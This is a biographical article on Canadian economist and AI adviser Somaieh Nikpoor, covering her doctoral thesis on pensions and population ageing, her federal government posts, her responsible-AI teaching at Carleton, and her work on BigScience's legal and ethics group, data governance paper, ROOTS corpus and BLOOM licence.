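# Somaieh Nikpoor: economist and AI adviser in the Canadian government

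## Economics training and government career

Somaieh Nikpoor is an economist who has worked on data science and artificial intelligence strategy in several Canadian federal departments. In 2021 and 2022 she also took part in BigScience, an open research workshop started by the AI company Hugging Face, where she co-chaired the legal and ethics group and co-wrote papers on language data. BigScience built a large language model, a system that learns to predict and produce language from a very large collection of text called a training corpus. Much of the work around that corpus concerned data governance, meaning the rules, roles and agreements that determine who may hold, use, share and remove data.

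BigScience is the best-documented part of Nikpoor's career because its members published papers under their own names. The main sources for the government posts are short biographical notes, mostly undated, from a university, a conference and a professional association. These notes describe Nikpoor as an economist and mention no legal qualification, although Nikpoor helped to run a group with "legal" in its name.

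### The doctoral thesis

Nikpoor earned a PhD in economics from the University of Ottawa with her 2017 thesis, *Three Essays on Modeling Aging Population*, in which she studied how pensions, saving and output change as a population ages. Her supervisor, Marcel Mérette, had published on the economics of ageing since the 1990s.

All three essays use an overlapping-generations model, a simulated economy in which several age groups coexist. In each period a new group enters, the oldest die, and the others move up one age group. People of working age earn wages, pay taxes and pension contributions, and save. Retired people live on pensions and savings. Firms hire the workers and rent capital financed by those savings. The economist solves for the wages and interest rates at which supply meets demand in every market, and can then enter a population forecast to see who gains and who loses. Nikpoor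 adapted a design that the economists Alan Auerbach and Laurence Kotlikoff developed in the 1980s.

Her opening essay is about how Canada divides workers between two public pension plans. Workers in Quebec pay into the Quebec Pension Plan, and workers everywhere else pay into the Canada Pension Plan. The Atlantic provinces, where the population is ageing fastest, therefore share a plan with Ontario and the west, where it is younger. Nikpoor treated both plans as pay-as-you-go, meaning each year's contributions fund that year's pensions. The contribution rate that balances such a plan depends on the size of the pension and the number of retirees per worker. A pension worth a quarter of the average wage requires contributions of 5 percent of pay with five workers per retiree, and 10 percent with two and a half.

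In the thesis's population projections, the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age rises between 2007 and 2030 from 20.6 to 47.2 in the Atlantic provinces, from 20.9 to 40.8 in Quebec and from 18.6 to 35.0 in the rest of Canada. Nikpoor calculated the balancing contribution rate in both years for one national plan, the existing split, and a separate plan for each region. Her benchmark is a single national plan in 2007, which balances at 10 percent of earnings; the real plans charged 9.9 percent. The other entries in the table are percentage changes from that benchmark, so a rise of 66 percent means a rate of about 16.6 percent of earnings.

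| Pension arrangement | 2007 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| One plan for all of Canada | 10% of earnings (benchmark) | 66% higher |
| Quebec separate, the other regions together (the existing system) | Quebec 10% higher; other regions about 3% lower | Quebec more than 100% higher; other regions 53% higher |
| A separate plan for each region | Atlantic 6% higher; rest of Canada 3% lower | Atlantic 100% higher |

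The 2007 results agree well with the raw population ratios. For 2030, those ratios would nearly double the national rate, well above Nikpoor's 66 percent. The retired population grows more slowly in her simulation than in the projections, perhaps because her oldest age group stops at 84. Some of her other simplifications have the opposite effect. The Canada Pension Plan has held a partial reserve since the reforms of the late 1990s, and a plan with investment income depends less on the number of current workers than a pure pay-as-you-go plan. Nikpoor acknowledges this and suggests that later research go beyond the pay-as-you-go assumption.

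Her estimate of transfers between regions is much less secure. She puts the hidden transfer from the rest of Canada to the Atlantic provinces at 16.8 billion dollars a year, based on Canada Pension Plan contributions of about 43.2 billion dollars in 2013–14. She reasonably calculates that Atlantic workers pay about an eighth of the total, or 5.4 billion dollars, because the rest of Canada has seven times as many workers. But she then writes that the Atlantic retired population is 1.6 percent larger than that of the rest of Canada, and so assigns Atlantic retirees 22.2 billion dollars in benefits. That would give more than half of the plan's pensions to a region with an eighth of its workers. She seems to have treated a 1.6 percent gap between the two regions' shares of older people as a gap in headcount.

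Her own ratios imply a transfer that is a small fraction of the one she reports. The rest of Canada has seven workers for each one in the Atlantic region, and it has 18.6 older people per 100 of working age, compared with 20.6 in the Atlantic region. Atlantic retirees therefore make up about 13.7 percent of the total and, at equal pensions, would draw 5.9 billion dollars. Subtracting the 5.4 billion that Atlantic workers pay in leaves a transfer of roughly 0.5 billion. The same calculation with the 2030 ratios gives about 1.6 billion, compared with the 18 billion Nikpoor reports. The transfer still goes to the Atlantic region and grows over time, as she found.

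The error also affects her conclusion about Quebec. Nikpoor writes in her abstract that Quebec benefits from having its own plan, but that the benefit is slowly disappearing. Her simulated contribution rates favour a joint plan from the start, because Quebec on its own must charge 10 percent more than a national plan would, and she says so when discussing them. The contribution rates are the better guide, because her case for a separate plan comes from a dollar comparison between what Quebec's workers would pay into a common plan and what they pay now, which leaves out the larger benefits that Quebec's retirees would draw from the common plan.

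The middle essay moves from pensions to saving. Economists use the term "rate of time preference" for the degree to which people prefer consumption now to consumption later. Most models since Paul Samuelson's work of 1937 have given each person one fixed rate for life. Together with the return on savings, that rate determines how spending changes with age:

C₂ / C₁ = [(1 + r) / (1 + ρ)]^σ

Here C₁ and C₂ are a person's consumption in one five-year age group and the next, r is the after-tax return on savings, and ρ is the rate of time preference. The exponent σ measures how readily people shift spending between periods. Nikpoor set the five-year interest rate at 0.18 and the tax on capital income at 0.24, which leaves savers a net return of 0.18 × 0.76 = 0.1368. Consumption rises with age if ρ is below this return and falls if ρ is above it. With the conventional fixed value she used for ρ,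 0.045, and σ at 1.25, consumption grows by about 11 percent every five years. A person in their early sixties would spend about 2.3 times as much as they did in their early twenties, and their spending would keep rising until death.

Real households do not spend this way. The National Transfer Accounts, a project in which more than 40 countries break down their national accounts by age, show private spending rising towards middle age and then falling. So Nikpoor took the observed pattern of spending in British data for 2010 as given and solved the equation for ρ at each age. ρ is about 0.09 if spending rises by 5 percent between one age group and the next, and about 0.18 if it falls by 5 percent.

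In the resulting curve, the rate of time preference starts low in early adulthood, passes the return on savings around age 40, and keeps rising until 59. It then declines unevenly until 80, after which it is flat. In the standard model, people build up assets while they work and run them down in retirement, but in Nikpoor's version they run assets down until about 40 and then save for the rest of their lives, because they spend so little in old age.

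Calculated this way, ρ includes everything that makes a person of 75 spend less than a person of 50, such as poor health and fewer chances to enjoy the money, so the curve should not be read as a measurement of impatience. Nikpoor writes that a critic could fairly claim her rate reflects such factors and not discounting at all. She also tried holding ρ fixed and letting σ vary with age, and concluded that spending data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. That conclusion seems too modest, because as long as ρ stays fixed below the return on savings, the equation implies that spending rises at every age for any positive σ. A changing σ could explain why spending growth slows before 40, but not why spending falls afterwards.

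In the last essay, Nikpoor ran both versions forward from 2010, again with British population projections, until the simulated economy settled into a new steady state in 2280. Output per person declines in both as the population ages. The version with a fixed rate understates the decline by a modest 0.65 percent on average between 2010 and 2080, because people in that version save more, which leaves each worker with more capital.

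The choice of version makes more difference to welfare, the satisfaction people get from consumption over their lives. With a rate that varies by age, ageing costs the generation that started work in 1970 about 1.6 percent of its welfare, and the generation of 2020 about 4.1 percent. With a fixed rate the losses are larger, even though output holds up better. Nikpoor concludes that the conventional method exaggerates the harm ageing does to welfare. But the two versions also put different weights on consumption in old age, so her comparison reflects differences in how welfare is measured as well as differences between the two economies. When she removed discounting, welfare was higher for most generations in the fixed-rate version. Her policy conclusion, that a government might respond differently depending on the model it trusts, is therefore more persuasive than any one welfare figure.

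### Posts in the federal government

The thesis does not involve machine learning. According to Iasa Global's *Somaieh Nikpoor*, an undated profile from an association of IT architects, she studied mathematical economics as an undergraduate, then became more interested in programming and less interested in abstract academic research.

Nikpoor's earliest documented government post was at the Advanced Analytics Lab of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada. Iasa Global lists her as a data scientist there and mentions an analytics project supporting federal social policy. A later speaker biography, Singapore Technology Week's *Dr. Somaieh Nikpoor*, credits her with leading the development and delivery of "numerous analytical products". Neither source names a product or gives a date, so the scale of the work is hard to judge.

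She went from the lab to Employment and Social Development Canada, whose programmes include the Canada Pension Plan, which she had modelled in her thesis. There is no sign that she worked on pensions there. She was a research advisor for AI and machine learning and, according to Iasa Global, experimented with machine learning models to see whether they could improve service delivery. There is no record of whether the department put any of the models into use.

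By October 2024 Nikpoor was Lead for Data Science and AI Strategy at Transport Canada, the only one of her federal posts that can be dated. According to Singapore Technology Week, the job involves designing plans for adopting AI and analytics "based on organizational readiness" and supporting policy initiatives on AI and data. Assessing readiness presumably means judging whether a department's staff, data and systems can handle new tools before it adopts them. The role shifted her work away from building models and more towards advising on their use. An undated Carleton University staff page, *Somaieh Nikpoor*, gives almost the same title but names only the Government of Canada as her employer.

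Lobbied Canada, a website that compiles lobbying records, lists an economic analyst named Somaieh Nikpoor at the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The entry shows one contact each from Mila (the Quebec AI research institute), HealthCareCAN and Music Canada. Mila's lobbying subjects include safe and responsible AI and renewed funding for Canada's national AI strategy, but the entry gives only each organisation's general interests, not the content of any conversation with Nikpoor. It also does not date the post, so she could have held it before or after her job at Transport Canada, and her present position remains uncertain.

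### Teaching and public speaking

Alongside her government work, Nikpoor has been an adjunct professor in the Technology Innovation Management programme at Carleton University's Sprott School of Business, in Ottawa. She taught its master's-level course on responsible AI in May and June 2024. The syllabus, Carleton University's *TIMG 5204, Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the best source on what she covered.

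Much of the course dealt with how to examine a particular AI system for ethical problems. Students picked a case, such as racial bias in a health algorithm, the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, or hiring software that rejected applicants because of their age. They identified the data and its biases, asked how those biases affected people's lives, and proposed remedies. They then assessed a system against the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, in the assignment that carried the most marks. For another task, each student watched a webinar on AI ethics and wrote at least five recommendations, each stating who should take what action. The instructor would then run a topic-modelling analysis, a statistical search for recurring themes, on all the submissions.

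Students assessed AI systems using a method called Z-Inspection. A team from several disciplines writes scenarios of how people will use a system in its real setting, looks for ethical tensions in them, and relates its findings to the European guidelines. One worked example in the course was a machine learning tool that helps emergency call handlers recognise cardiac arrest. Carleton University's *Trustworthy AI Lab* page lists Nikpoor as a member of the lab and a certified teacher of the method.

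A syllabus is only weak evidence of what its instructor thinks, and this course changed instructors within a year. Carleton University's *TIMG 5204, Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Gloria Sánchez-Cuevas as the instructor and keeps most of Nikpoor's assignments. Sánchez-Cuevas gave one session to ethical theory and another to privacy, and made Z-Inspection optional. Nikpoor's version followed the European guidelines more closely and included a block of readings on human rights and a session on algorithmic impact assessment, the practice of examining the likely effects of an automated system. This emphasis on procedure fits her day job advising departments on AI, though the programme may have settled some of the content before she arrived.

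Nikpoor has also volunteered in the same field. Her Iasa Global profile describes her as the "AI ethics stream owner" at Aggregate Intellect, an AI learning community, where she selected and wrote material to help others learn about the subject. The profile gives no dates or titles for that material.

Her best-documented solo public appearance is a talk at Singapore Technology Week on 10 October 2024, "Harnessing AI for Public Good: Ethical AI Strategies and Governance in the Canadian Public Sector". The event listing gives the title, date and stage but no summary, so it is unclear from the listing which rules she favoured or how well she thought Canadian departments were doing.

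## The legal and ethics group at BigScience

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, which respectively built and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) write in *BigScience* that the talks began with what the computer's nearly 2,700 graphics processors could offer AI research. The participants soon settled on training a language model with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Companies were training most models of that size in private, and the founders wanted outside researchers to help build and examine one. Their application for a public grant of computing time stressed openness, inclusion and responsibility. The project started in January 2021, held its launch event that May and ended its organised work with a workshop in May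 2022.

The grant covered only computing. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it had no way to pay contributors, and most of the 24 people who answered a closing survey had joined as volunteers. The informal set-up also let people join without much oversight from their employers, so Nikpoor could have taken part in a personal capacity even if she was working for a federal department at the time.

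Estimates of the project's size depend on who counts as a participant. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) reports over 1,000 participants from 60 countries in 30 working groups. Akiki and colleagues put registrations at over 1,200, but could trace direct contributions to the released work from only 365 people. The 308 whose residence they could establish lived in 38 countries. Much of the gap exists because everyone who signed up began as an "advisor", who had to do little more than read a newsletter every two weeks and offer comments.

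People who wanted to do more added their names to BigScience's shared online list of working groups. The organisers wanted researchers and people with professional expertise relevant to the social side of the project, and they warned that it was not a good place to learn about AI or find a mentor. People who wanted to chair a group nominated themselves in the same document. If nobody did, the organisers approached someone with suitable skills. Existing chairs had a say over anyone who wanted to join them, and the organising group voted when it had to make a choice. Wolf could ask a chair to step down for doing too little. The organisers admitted that the process would involve "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

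Chairs mostly coordinated. They ran the group's decision-making, wrote regular summaries, attended fortnightly calls with all the other chairs, kept the introductory material up to date and upheld the code of conduct. But if nobody else in a group was active, its chairs had to produce a minimal version of the work themselves. Someone listed as a chair may therefore have written much of a group's output or mainly coordinated other people's work.

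### Nikpoor and the other co-chairs

Nikpoor co-chaired the Legal and Ethical Scholarship group with Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Giada Pistilli and David Lansky. The second part of *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) describes Muñoz Ferrandis as a regulatory affairs counsel at Hugging Face who was writing a doctorate on open source and standards. Pistilli was Hugging Face's ethicist and a doctoral candidate in philosophy at the Sorbonne. The chairs' fields included law, philosophy and economics, though Lansky's is unclear.

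About sixty people signed up for the group. They included Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who oversaw all the work on the dataset, and Danish Contractor, an AI researcher who later became a public contact for the model licence. The group began as a subgroup of the data effort. Its narrow task was to discuss legal topics in data governance and report its conclusions to a larger data governance group. Nikpoor is not on the larger group's membership list, so she probably came to co-write the data governance paper through the legal group.

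Its remit soon widened. Akiki and colleagues credit the group with a "special role" in laying the foundation for the other groups' work, and single out an ethical charter, a licence for the model and a week-long legal hackathon as visible results.

Nikpoor was also an ordinary member of the Privacy group, which five other people chaired. Its members studied the technical, ethical and legal sides of privacy, and planned to remove personal information from the final training data. She and the other three legal co-chairs also belonged to a third group, which prepared policies for sharing the model and dataset. These memberships don't show how much she did in either group.

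*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the model that BigScience trained, credits Nikpoor under "Dataset" and "Broader Impacts", two headings with more than a hundred names each. Muñoz Ferrandis, Lansky and Contractor are listed under "Broader Impacts" and "Applications", and many other members of the legal group are also under "Applications". This is consistent with Nikpoor having worked more on data than on the licence, but the headings are too broad to be strong evidence.

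### The legal survey and the hackathon

The group's starting document for newcomers was titled "Diagnostics of Legal Landscape for BigScience". As a chair, Nikpoor shared responsibility for keeping such material up to date, whoever wrote it. The group also collected legal questions from all the other working groups. One was whether copyright in a source text carries over to a dataset that contains it, and then to a model trained on that dataset. Others were whether researchers can use protected text more freely than companies can, and what researchers owe the people whose personal details appear on web pages.

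The answers differ from country to country, and the project had members and texts from dozens of countries. The group got help from New York University's Public Interest Law Center, which runs a programme in which students do free legal research for selected organisations. It accepted BigScience in collaboration with the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. According to BigScience, more than 30 students spent the first week of January 2022 on the questions. They were taking a master of laws degree, and most had already qualified as lawyers in their home countries, so they could research legal systems that American students would have known much less well.

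The students drafted hundreds of pages, including a legal playbook for researchers who work with language data. The playbook came out in March 2022. According to the OECD's entry, *Legal Playbook for Natural Language Processing Researchers (BigScience)*, it contains an overview of each country's legal system, followed by answers to common questions on intellectual property, licensing, privacy, text mining and prohibited content. The entry lists ten countries, including Canada but not the United States, while Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis count nine jurisdictions. The playbook carries a warning that it is not legal advice and reflects the law at the time of writing. That warning matters more now because the European Union adopted its AI Act after the students did their research.

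Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis credit the students and the members of the Legal and Ethical Scholarship working group and the Organization working group. They do not name Nikpoor, and neither does BigScience in its announcement of the hackathon. There is no evidence that she worked on the chapter on Canada, although her knowledge of the federal government would have been relevant. At most, her position as co-chair makes it likely that she helped gather the questions.

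The hackathons continued after the project ended. In March 2023, BigScience (2023) asked students for around 50 hours of research each, on licence clauses and on how artists, writers and social media users could assert rights over their data. Hugging Face's *AI Legal Hackathons* page has memos from that year and from 2024, when the subjects included deepfakes and workplace privacy. The memos carry their student authors' names, but the page gives no such names for the 2022 playbook.

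### The ethical charter

BigScience also needed people from many countries and disciplines to reach some agreement on values. Pistilli and her co-authors thought that virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duty) were poorly suited to this because each works towards a unified definition of values. They turned to the Confucian idea of harmony, under which values can coexist even when they conflict. The contrast is a little unfair to the Western traditions. W. D. Ross, for example, built a well-known theory of duty around several basic duties with no fixed ranking.

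The drafters chose five core values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. In the charter, they called these values intrinsic, meaning that they matter for their own sake. Other values are extrinsic, meaning that they are useful for achieving the intrinsic ones, and the project could replace them over time. For instance, working across disciplines was a means to inclusivity.

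Even this limited agreement took months. Participants met every two weeks and commented on the draft in between. Akiki and colleagues recall that emotions entered the debates over definitions, and that more people took part once there was a first draft to react to. The organisers put the last version to participants in a questionnaire. This brought in people who had no time for long ethical discussions, but it left less room for nuance on individual points.

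The charter does not rank its values, so it could not settle a dispute between values such as openness and responsibility. The project relied on consensus to settle these disputes, which in practice meant talking until the participants had dealt with every major objection. In a few cases they gave up on consensus and asked one of the core organisers to decide.

BigScience's charter lists no individual authors. It describes a bottom-up process in which participants contributed their views and experts in applied ethics and law then made a final revision. Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis trained in those fields, but Nikpoor is an economist, so if she contributed, it was more likely in the earlier discussions.

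### The model licence

The conflict between openness and responsibility became a practical problem when BigScience had to decide how to release BLOOM. BigScience wanted researchers everywhere to be able to study the model, but anyone who could download it could also misuse it. The group first considered a ban on commercial use. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in the fourth part of *Social Context of LLMs* that it changed course because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. A ban would have blocked harmless uses by companies without stopping someone with no commercial motive from using the model to harass people.

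So BigScience restricted particular uses instead. It worked with the RAIL Initiative, which had promoted such "responsible AI licences" since 2019. The resulting RAIL License v1.0 (BigScience, 2022) lets anyone use, modify and redistribute BLOOM free of charge, subject to an attached list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licensor claims no rights in the text users generate, but users must still obey the restrictions when they use that text. To decide what to forbid, the drafters drew on the model's documentation, participants' views, scientific evidence and regulatory proposals such as the EU's AI Act.

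The licence's weak point is enforcement. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a large group of volunteers with no legal entity, and it is hard to see who among them would take a violator to court. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but that would do little to stop someone running a downloaded copy on their own computer. In its guidance on a later, general version, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to whoever releases a model and concedes that restrictions may not prevent misuse. It argues that they still deter people because enforcement always remains possible.

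The licence nevertheless had influence beyond BigScience. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was released under terms adapted from the BLOOM licence.

The sources credit several people and groups for the licence. The RAIL Initiative's post *From RAIL to Open RAIL* says it was developed jointly with BigScience. Jernite, Talat and colleagues credit the legal and ethics group and the groups responsible for evaluation and documentation. For the general version, the named contacts are Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor, while Jenny Lee is thanked for the licence and Pistilli, among others, for the accompanying post. Nikpoor is not named in any of these credits. She belonged to two of the groups closest to the licence, and as a participant she was in a loose sense one of its licensors, but there is no basis for calling her one of its drafters.

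Muñoz Ferrandis and Pistilli may be so much more visible partly because they worked at Hugging Face, which hosted the project and often put its own resources into meeting deadlines. Its employees also wrote most of the public accounts. A volunteer chair could have done a good deal of work in calls and shared documents without being mentioned in any of those accounts.

### How Nikpoor came to join

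There is no published account of how Nikpoor heard about BigScience or became a chair. The simplest explanation is that she volunteered, since the sign-up list was open and an economist working on AI could reasonably claim relevant professional expertise.

It is also possible that the organisers invited Nikpoor. Early in the project, they contacted universities, national libraries, grassroots organisations and advocacy groups, looking for people who knew about technology regulation and governance. They also asked individual participants what would make it easier for them to serve as chairs. In 2022 Nikpoor gave her affiliation as the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which is roughly the kind of organisation they were looking for. But she may have joined CAIDP after BigScience, and there is no evidence that the organisers contacted it.

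The sign-up lists suggest that she joined fairly early. Her name is tenth of about sixty in the legal group. In the Privacy group, the first 22 names, including hers, are in alphabetical order, and the rest are in no clear order, as if people had added themselves to an existing list. This is weak evidence, because neither list has dates and members could have inserted their names anywhere.

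## The joint papers on language data

Nikpoor is listed as an author of three BigScience papers. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) is the closest to the legal group's work. It proposes a way for people in many countries to share text for AI while keeping some control over it. The paper has 21 authors and was presented in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Nikpoor gave her affiliation as CAIDP. The other two papers describe ROOTS, the training corpus that BigScience assembled, and BLOOM, the model trained on it.

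### The problem

Developers of large language models want text of every kind because they can't know what people will use the models for. BERT, an influential early model, was trained on 3.3 billion words. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most developers got this text from the web, and the people who wrote it or appeared in it rarely had a say in how it was used.

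Jernite and colleagues found that the usual ways of sharing datasets left these people out. Established archives such as the Linguistic Data Consortium keep datasets unchanged for years, which lets researchers repeat each other's experiments, but the archive alone decides who may use them and how. Open platforms let anyone upload a dataset and rely on the uploader to judge whether it is legal. Volunteers have also rebuilt datasets that companies kept private. Old copies can circulate for years after someone asks to have personal details removed.

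Researchers want a dataset that never changes, which conflicts with a right to have data removed. The closest existing model the authors found was Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors write their own rules and build many of their own tools. Even there, open licences can clash with the wishes of Indigenous communities that fear others will exploit their knowledge.

### Eight values

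The proposal starts from eight values. One of them includes contestation, the right of a person or group to object to the use of their data and ask for its removal.

| Value | Meaning in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Everyone has equal access to cultural resources and can use language technology without meeting prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | People and communities control whether public resources include their language data |
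| Privacy | People control who can see information that identifies them |
| Just rewards | People and communities share in the benefits that others gain from their language and data |
| Licensing and attribution | People have legal control over their data and their work |
| Local knowledge | Local values take precedence in local decisions |
| Participation | The values change with the needs and feedback of those involved |
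| Beneficence | A rule of doing no harm limits all the other values |

The list came from planning documents written mainly by the three leaders of the data governance group. One leader read these in chronological order and marked every value that a passage stated or implied. About ten people then discussed the marked passages, wrote definitions together in meetings, and named the values afterwards. They wanted a basic set within two months, before many more people joined. The group later grew to more than fifty.

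Early drafts covered licensing, privacy, benevolence, autonomy and inclusion. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia pressed for a fair share of the benefits, because fully open data can make it easy for outsiders to exploit a community's language. The group also checked its values against human rights documents, which supported non-discrimination, privacy and just rewards. But those documents deal mainly with what states owe individuals, while language data also passes between companies and communities. Scholars have also questioned how universal the documents' view of humanity is. The group therefore added local knowledge and participation to its values.

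Unlike BigScience's ethical charter, this list gives some guidance on priorities, since local values come first in local decisions and the rule against harm limits everything else. Its weakness is that a small group building a language model chose the values for everyone else. The authors acknowledge that they represent only a few of the world's cultures. They propose participation as a remedy, but outsiders can change the list only if there is a working organisation that lets them do so.

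### From author to developer

The proposal has six kinds of actor, and one organisation can have several roles. Rights-holders are people and organisations with legal rights in a text, whether they wrote it, own it or appear in it. Providers bring text into the system, hosts store it, and modelers use it to develop AI models. All of them have representatives in the Data Stewardship Organization, a coordinating body. Helpers, including advocacy groups and lawyers from each region, advise on the law and on the interests of people the technology affects.

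Suppose a journalist writes an article for a newspaper, which owns the rights and wants to make it available for research. The newspaper is then both rights-holder and provider. It licenses the article to a host, perhaps a national library, for non-profit research only. In return, it may ask for access to anything the library makes from the article, such as a version without personal details. A developer who wants the article signs a second agreement with the library, and must accept the newspaper's restrictions, any that the library has added, and a ban on passing the text to others.

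The authors call this rule "flow-down". Everyone in the chain must pass on the restrictions they received along with any new ones, so restrictions can build up but should never disappear. A provider that has only compiled other people's writing can't grant more than those people's rights allow.

Combining sources makes this much harder. A corpus with 200 providers could come with 200 licences, and a developer would have to comply with all of them. The Data Stewardship Organization would offer a standard licence to providers who can't afford lawyers. It would also sort other licences into categories, so that hosts could work out which restrictions apply to a combined dataset. Providers could still write their own terms. The authors say a standard licence should not displace, for example, a licence based on Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves.

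### A request for removal

Suppose a woman in Spain finds that a dataset held by a Spanish host includes a post she wrote in a private online group, with her name and details of an illness. A research institute had collected the post and supplied it to the host along with thousands of others. She asks the host to remove it.

The host decides whether her request is valid, using guidelines that take account of local law. The EU's data protection law would give her a strong case. The authors want hosts around the world partly because of cases like hers, since a host in her legal system is more likely to share her understanding of her rights. But they describe no way to appeal if the host refuses. The Data Stewardship Organization would not be a party to the agreements, so she would presumably have to go to a regulator or a court.

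If the host agrees, it deletes the post from its dataset. This duty applies only to the host, so the institute may still have its copy and the post may still be online.

Developers who downloaded the dataset earlier also have the post. The ban on sharing text should stop their copies from spreading, and the host may require them to fetch a fresh version after a fixed period. With a six-month period, a developer could keep the post for almost six months after the host deleted it. Fresh copies also have a drawback for research, because two teams using the same dataset at different times may train on slightly different text.

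A model already trained on the post would probably stay as it is, because deleting the text doesn't undo its effect on the model's parameters. The surest remedy is to train the model again without the post, but BLOOM's training took three and a half months on a supercomputer. Jernite and colleagues require hosts to remove text from datasets but set no rule for models already trained on it. They knew that people can sometimes extract personal information from a model, and wrote that data governance should reduce this risk when hosts share data. That could protect people from future models, but it wouldn't help the woman with an existing one.

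### The draft contract

The authors attached a draft contract between providers and hosts, marked version 0.1. Legal scholars and other members of the data governance effort worked on it. Nikpoor may have been one of them, given her role in the legal group, but the authors did not name the drafters.

The contract is inconsistent about how long it lasts. The provider grants an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence, yet either side can end the agreement if the other breaches it and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days. Either side can also leave by choice if it gives reasons and 60 days' notice and is willing to renegotiate. Both must then stop using the data within 14 days and delete it. A provider who changed its mind could therefore expect deletion about 74 days after giving notice, unless the law required the host to keep something longer. The agreement also ends when the provider's intellectual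 property rights expire.

A court might reconcile some of this by reading "irrevocable" to mean that the provider can withdraw only through the termination clause, but "perpetual" is harder to reconcile. A provider who read only the grant would misunderstand the agreement.

Termination does not affect existing "Derived Work", which the draft defines as any artifact made with the data. That appears to include trained models. A developer halfway through a training run as long as BLOOM's could finish it during the notice period and keep the result. Such a rule makes practical sense, because few organisations would spend months training a model that any one of several hundred providers could later force them to withdraw. But it makes a provider's right to leave worth much less once someone has trained a model on its data.

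The contract also has weaker provisions for contesting the use of data than the proposal it accompanies, with no specific clause on removal requests from individuals. The host must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove personal data before using a dataset. If it learns of a claim, it must stop using the data until the parties resolve the matter. The draft also refers to a governing-law clause that does not exist, a serious gap in a contract for parties in different countries. Disputes go first to a process overseen by the BigScience community, a year-long project with no legal entity, although the contract could stay in force for decades.

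Nikpoor and her co-authors call legal agreements "one of the most difficult hurdles" they met. Each agreement has to respect the data's copyright terms and the laws of the regions where the parties work. American law allows some copying as fair use, while Japan and Europe have passed rules that make text mining easier for researchers. European data protection law may require consent that a person can later withdraw, and they considered it an open question how far that law reached beyond Europe. They used their shared values to decide what the agreements should achieve. Those values give lawyers a common aim, but they don't determine which country's law applies when, for example, a Kenyan provider, a French host and an American developer disagree.

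### ROOTS and BLOOM

BigScience had limited computing time to train a model, so it could not wait for answers to all these questions. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the training corpus that BigScience built, which contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

About 62 percent of the text came from sources that participants had selected and documented. Volunteers listed 252 sources, many at hackathons held with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. Other participants suggested websites, and the team retrieved those sites' pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the project if they agreed to choose sources and guide the processing.

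The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text also based on Common Crawl. Native speakers helped set filters to remove spam and machine-written pages. The filters removed about 5 percent of the Basque documents and 49 percent of the Bengali ones. The quality of the raw text clearly varied, but the speakers also chose different thresholds.

The amount of text varied widely between languages. English made up 30 percent of the corpus, Simplified Chinese 16 percent and French 13 percent. The 22 languages that Laurençon and colleagues class as African are nearly half of the natural languages in ROOTS but account for about 0.03 percent of the text. Tumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, has only 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. The project included many languages that other developers had neglected but could not give them much weight in the model.

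OSCAR was also hard to reconcile with the values of consent and privacy. The team included it because they wanted a model they could compare with earlier ones trained on web text, and because without it they were about a third short of the text they needed. Laurençon and colleagues admit that it is "next to impossible" to identify everyone who contributed to a web crawl and ask for their consent. They removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar details from OSCAR by searching for standard patterns. They had built a tool that could recognise names in many languages, but ran out of time to assess its effects on such a large corpus.

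BigScience used ROOTS to train BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. In English tests at the time, BLOOM was about as accurate as an early version of GPT-3 and less accurate than newer models trained mainly on English. AI models have since advanced so much that these results are only of historical interest, but the detailed record of BLOOM's data is more useful today.

### How much of the proposal BigScience carried out

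According to Le Scao and colleagues, there was too little time before training to fully establish the international organisation. BigScience did ask some providers for explicit permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. It also kept sources separate until the last stages of processing so that it could trace texts to their origin and handle each source according to its own terms.

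The team then decided source by source what it could release, based on licences, privacy risks and its agreements with the original custodians. It distributed 223 of the 498 datasets, or 45 percent. Researchers who needed the whole corpus had to apply through a form. The data was available through Hugging Face's platform rather than a network of regional hosts. BigScience had carried out the parts of the plan that one project could do alone, such as asking permission and keeping records, but the rest depended on many institutions joining a shared system.

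### Nikpoor's part in the papers

Nikpoor is sixteenth of the 21 authors in the governance paper's official citation. The paper does not explain the order of the names or say who wrote which parts, so its arguments are best read as the group's shared position. Her CAIDP affiliation does not mean that CAIDP endorsed the proposal.

The ROOTS paper is more helpful because it briefly describes what each of its 54 authors did. Nikpoor's note credits her with jointly leading work on the "ethical/legal charter" and helping with the paper's discussion of ethics. Since the charter names no authors, this is the clearest evidence of her role in it, and it suggests that she did more than take part in the early discussions. The note doesn't name the other leaders or identify any passage as hers. Pistilli also helped write the section on ethical considerations, which explains how the team tried to apply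 the charter and discusses the problem of consent in web text.

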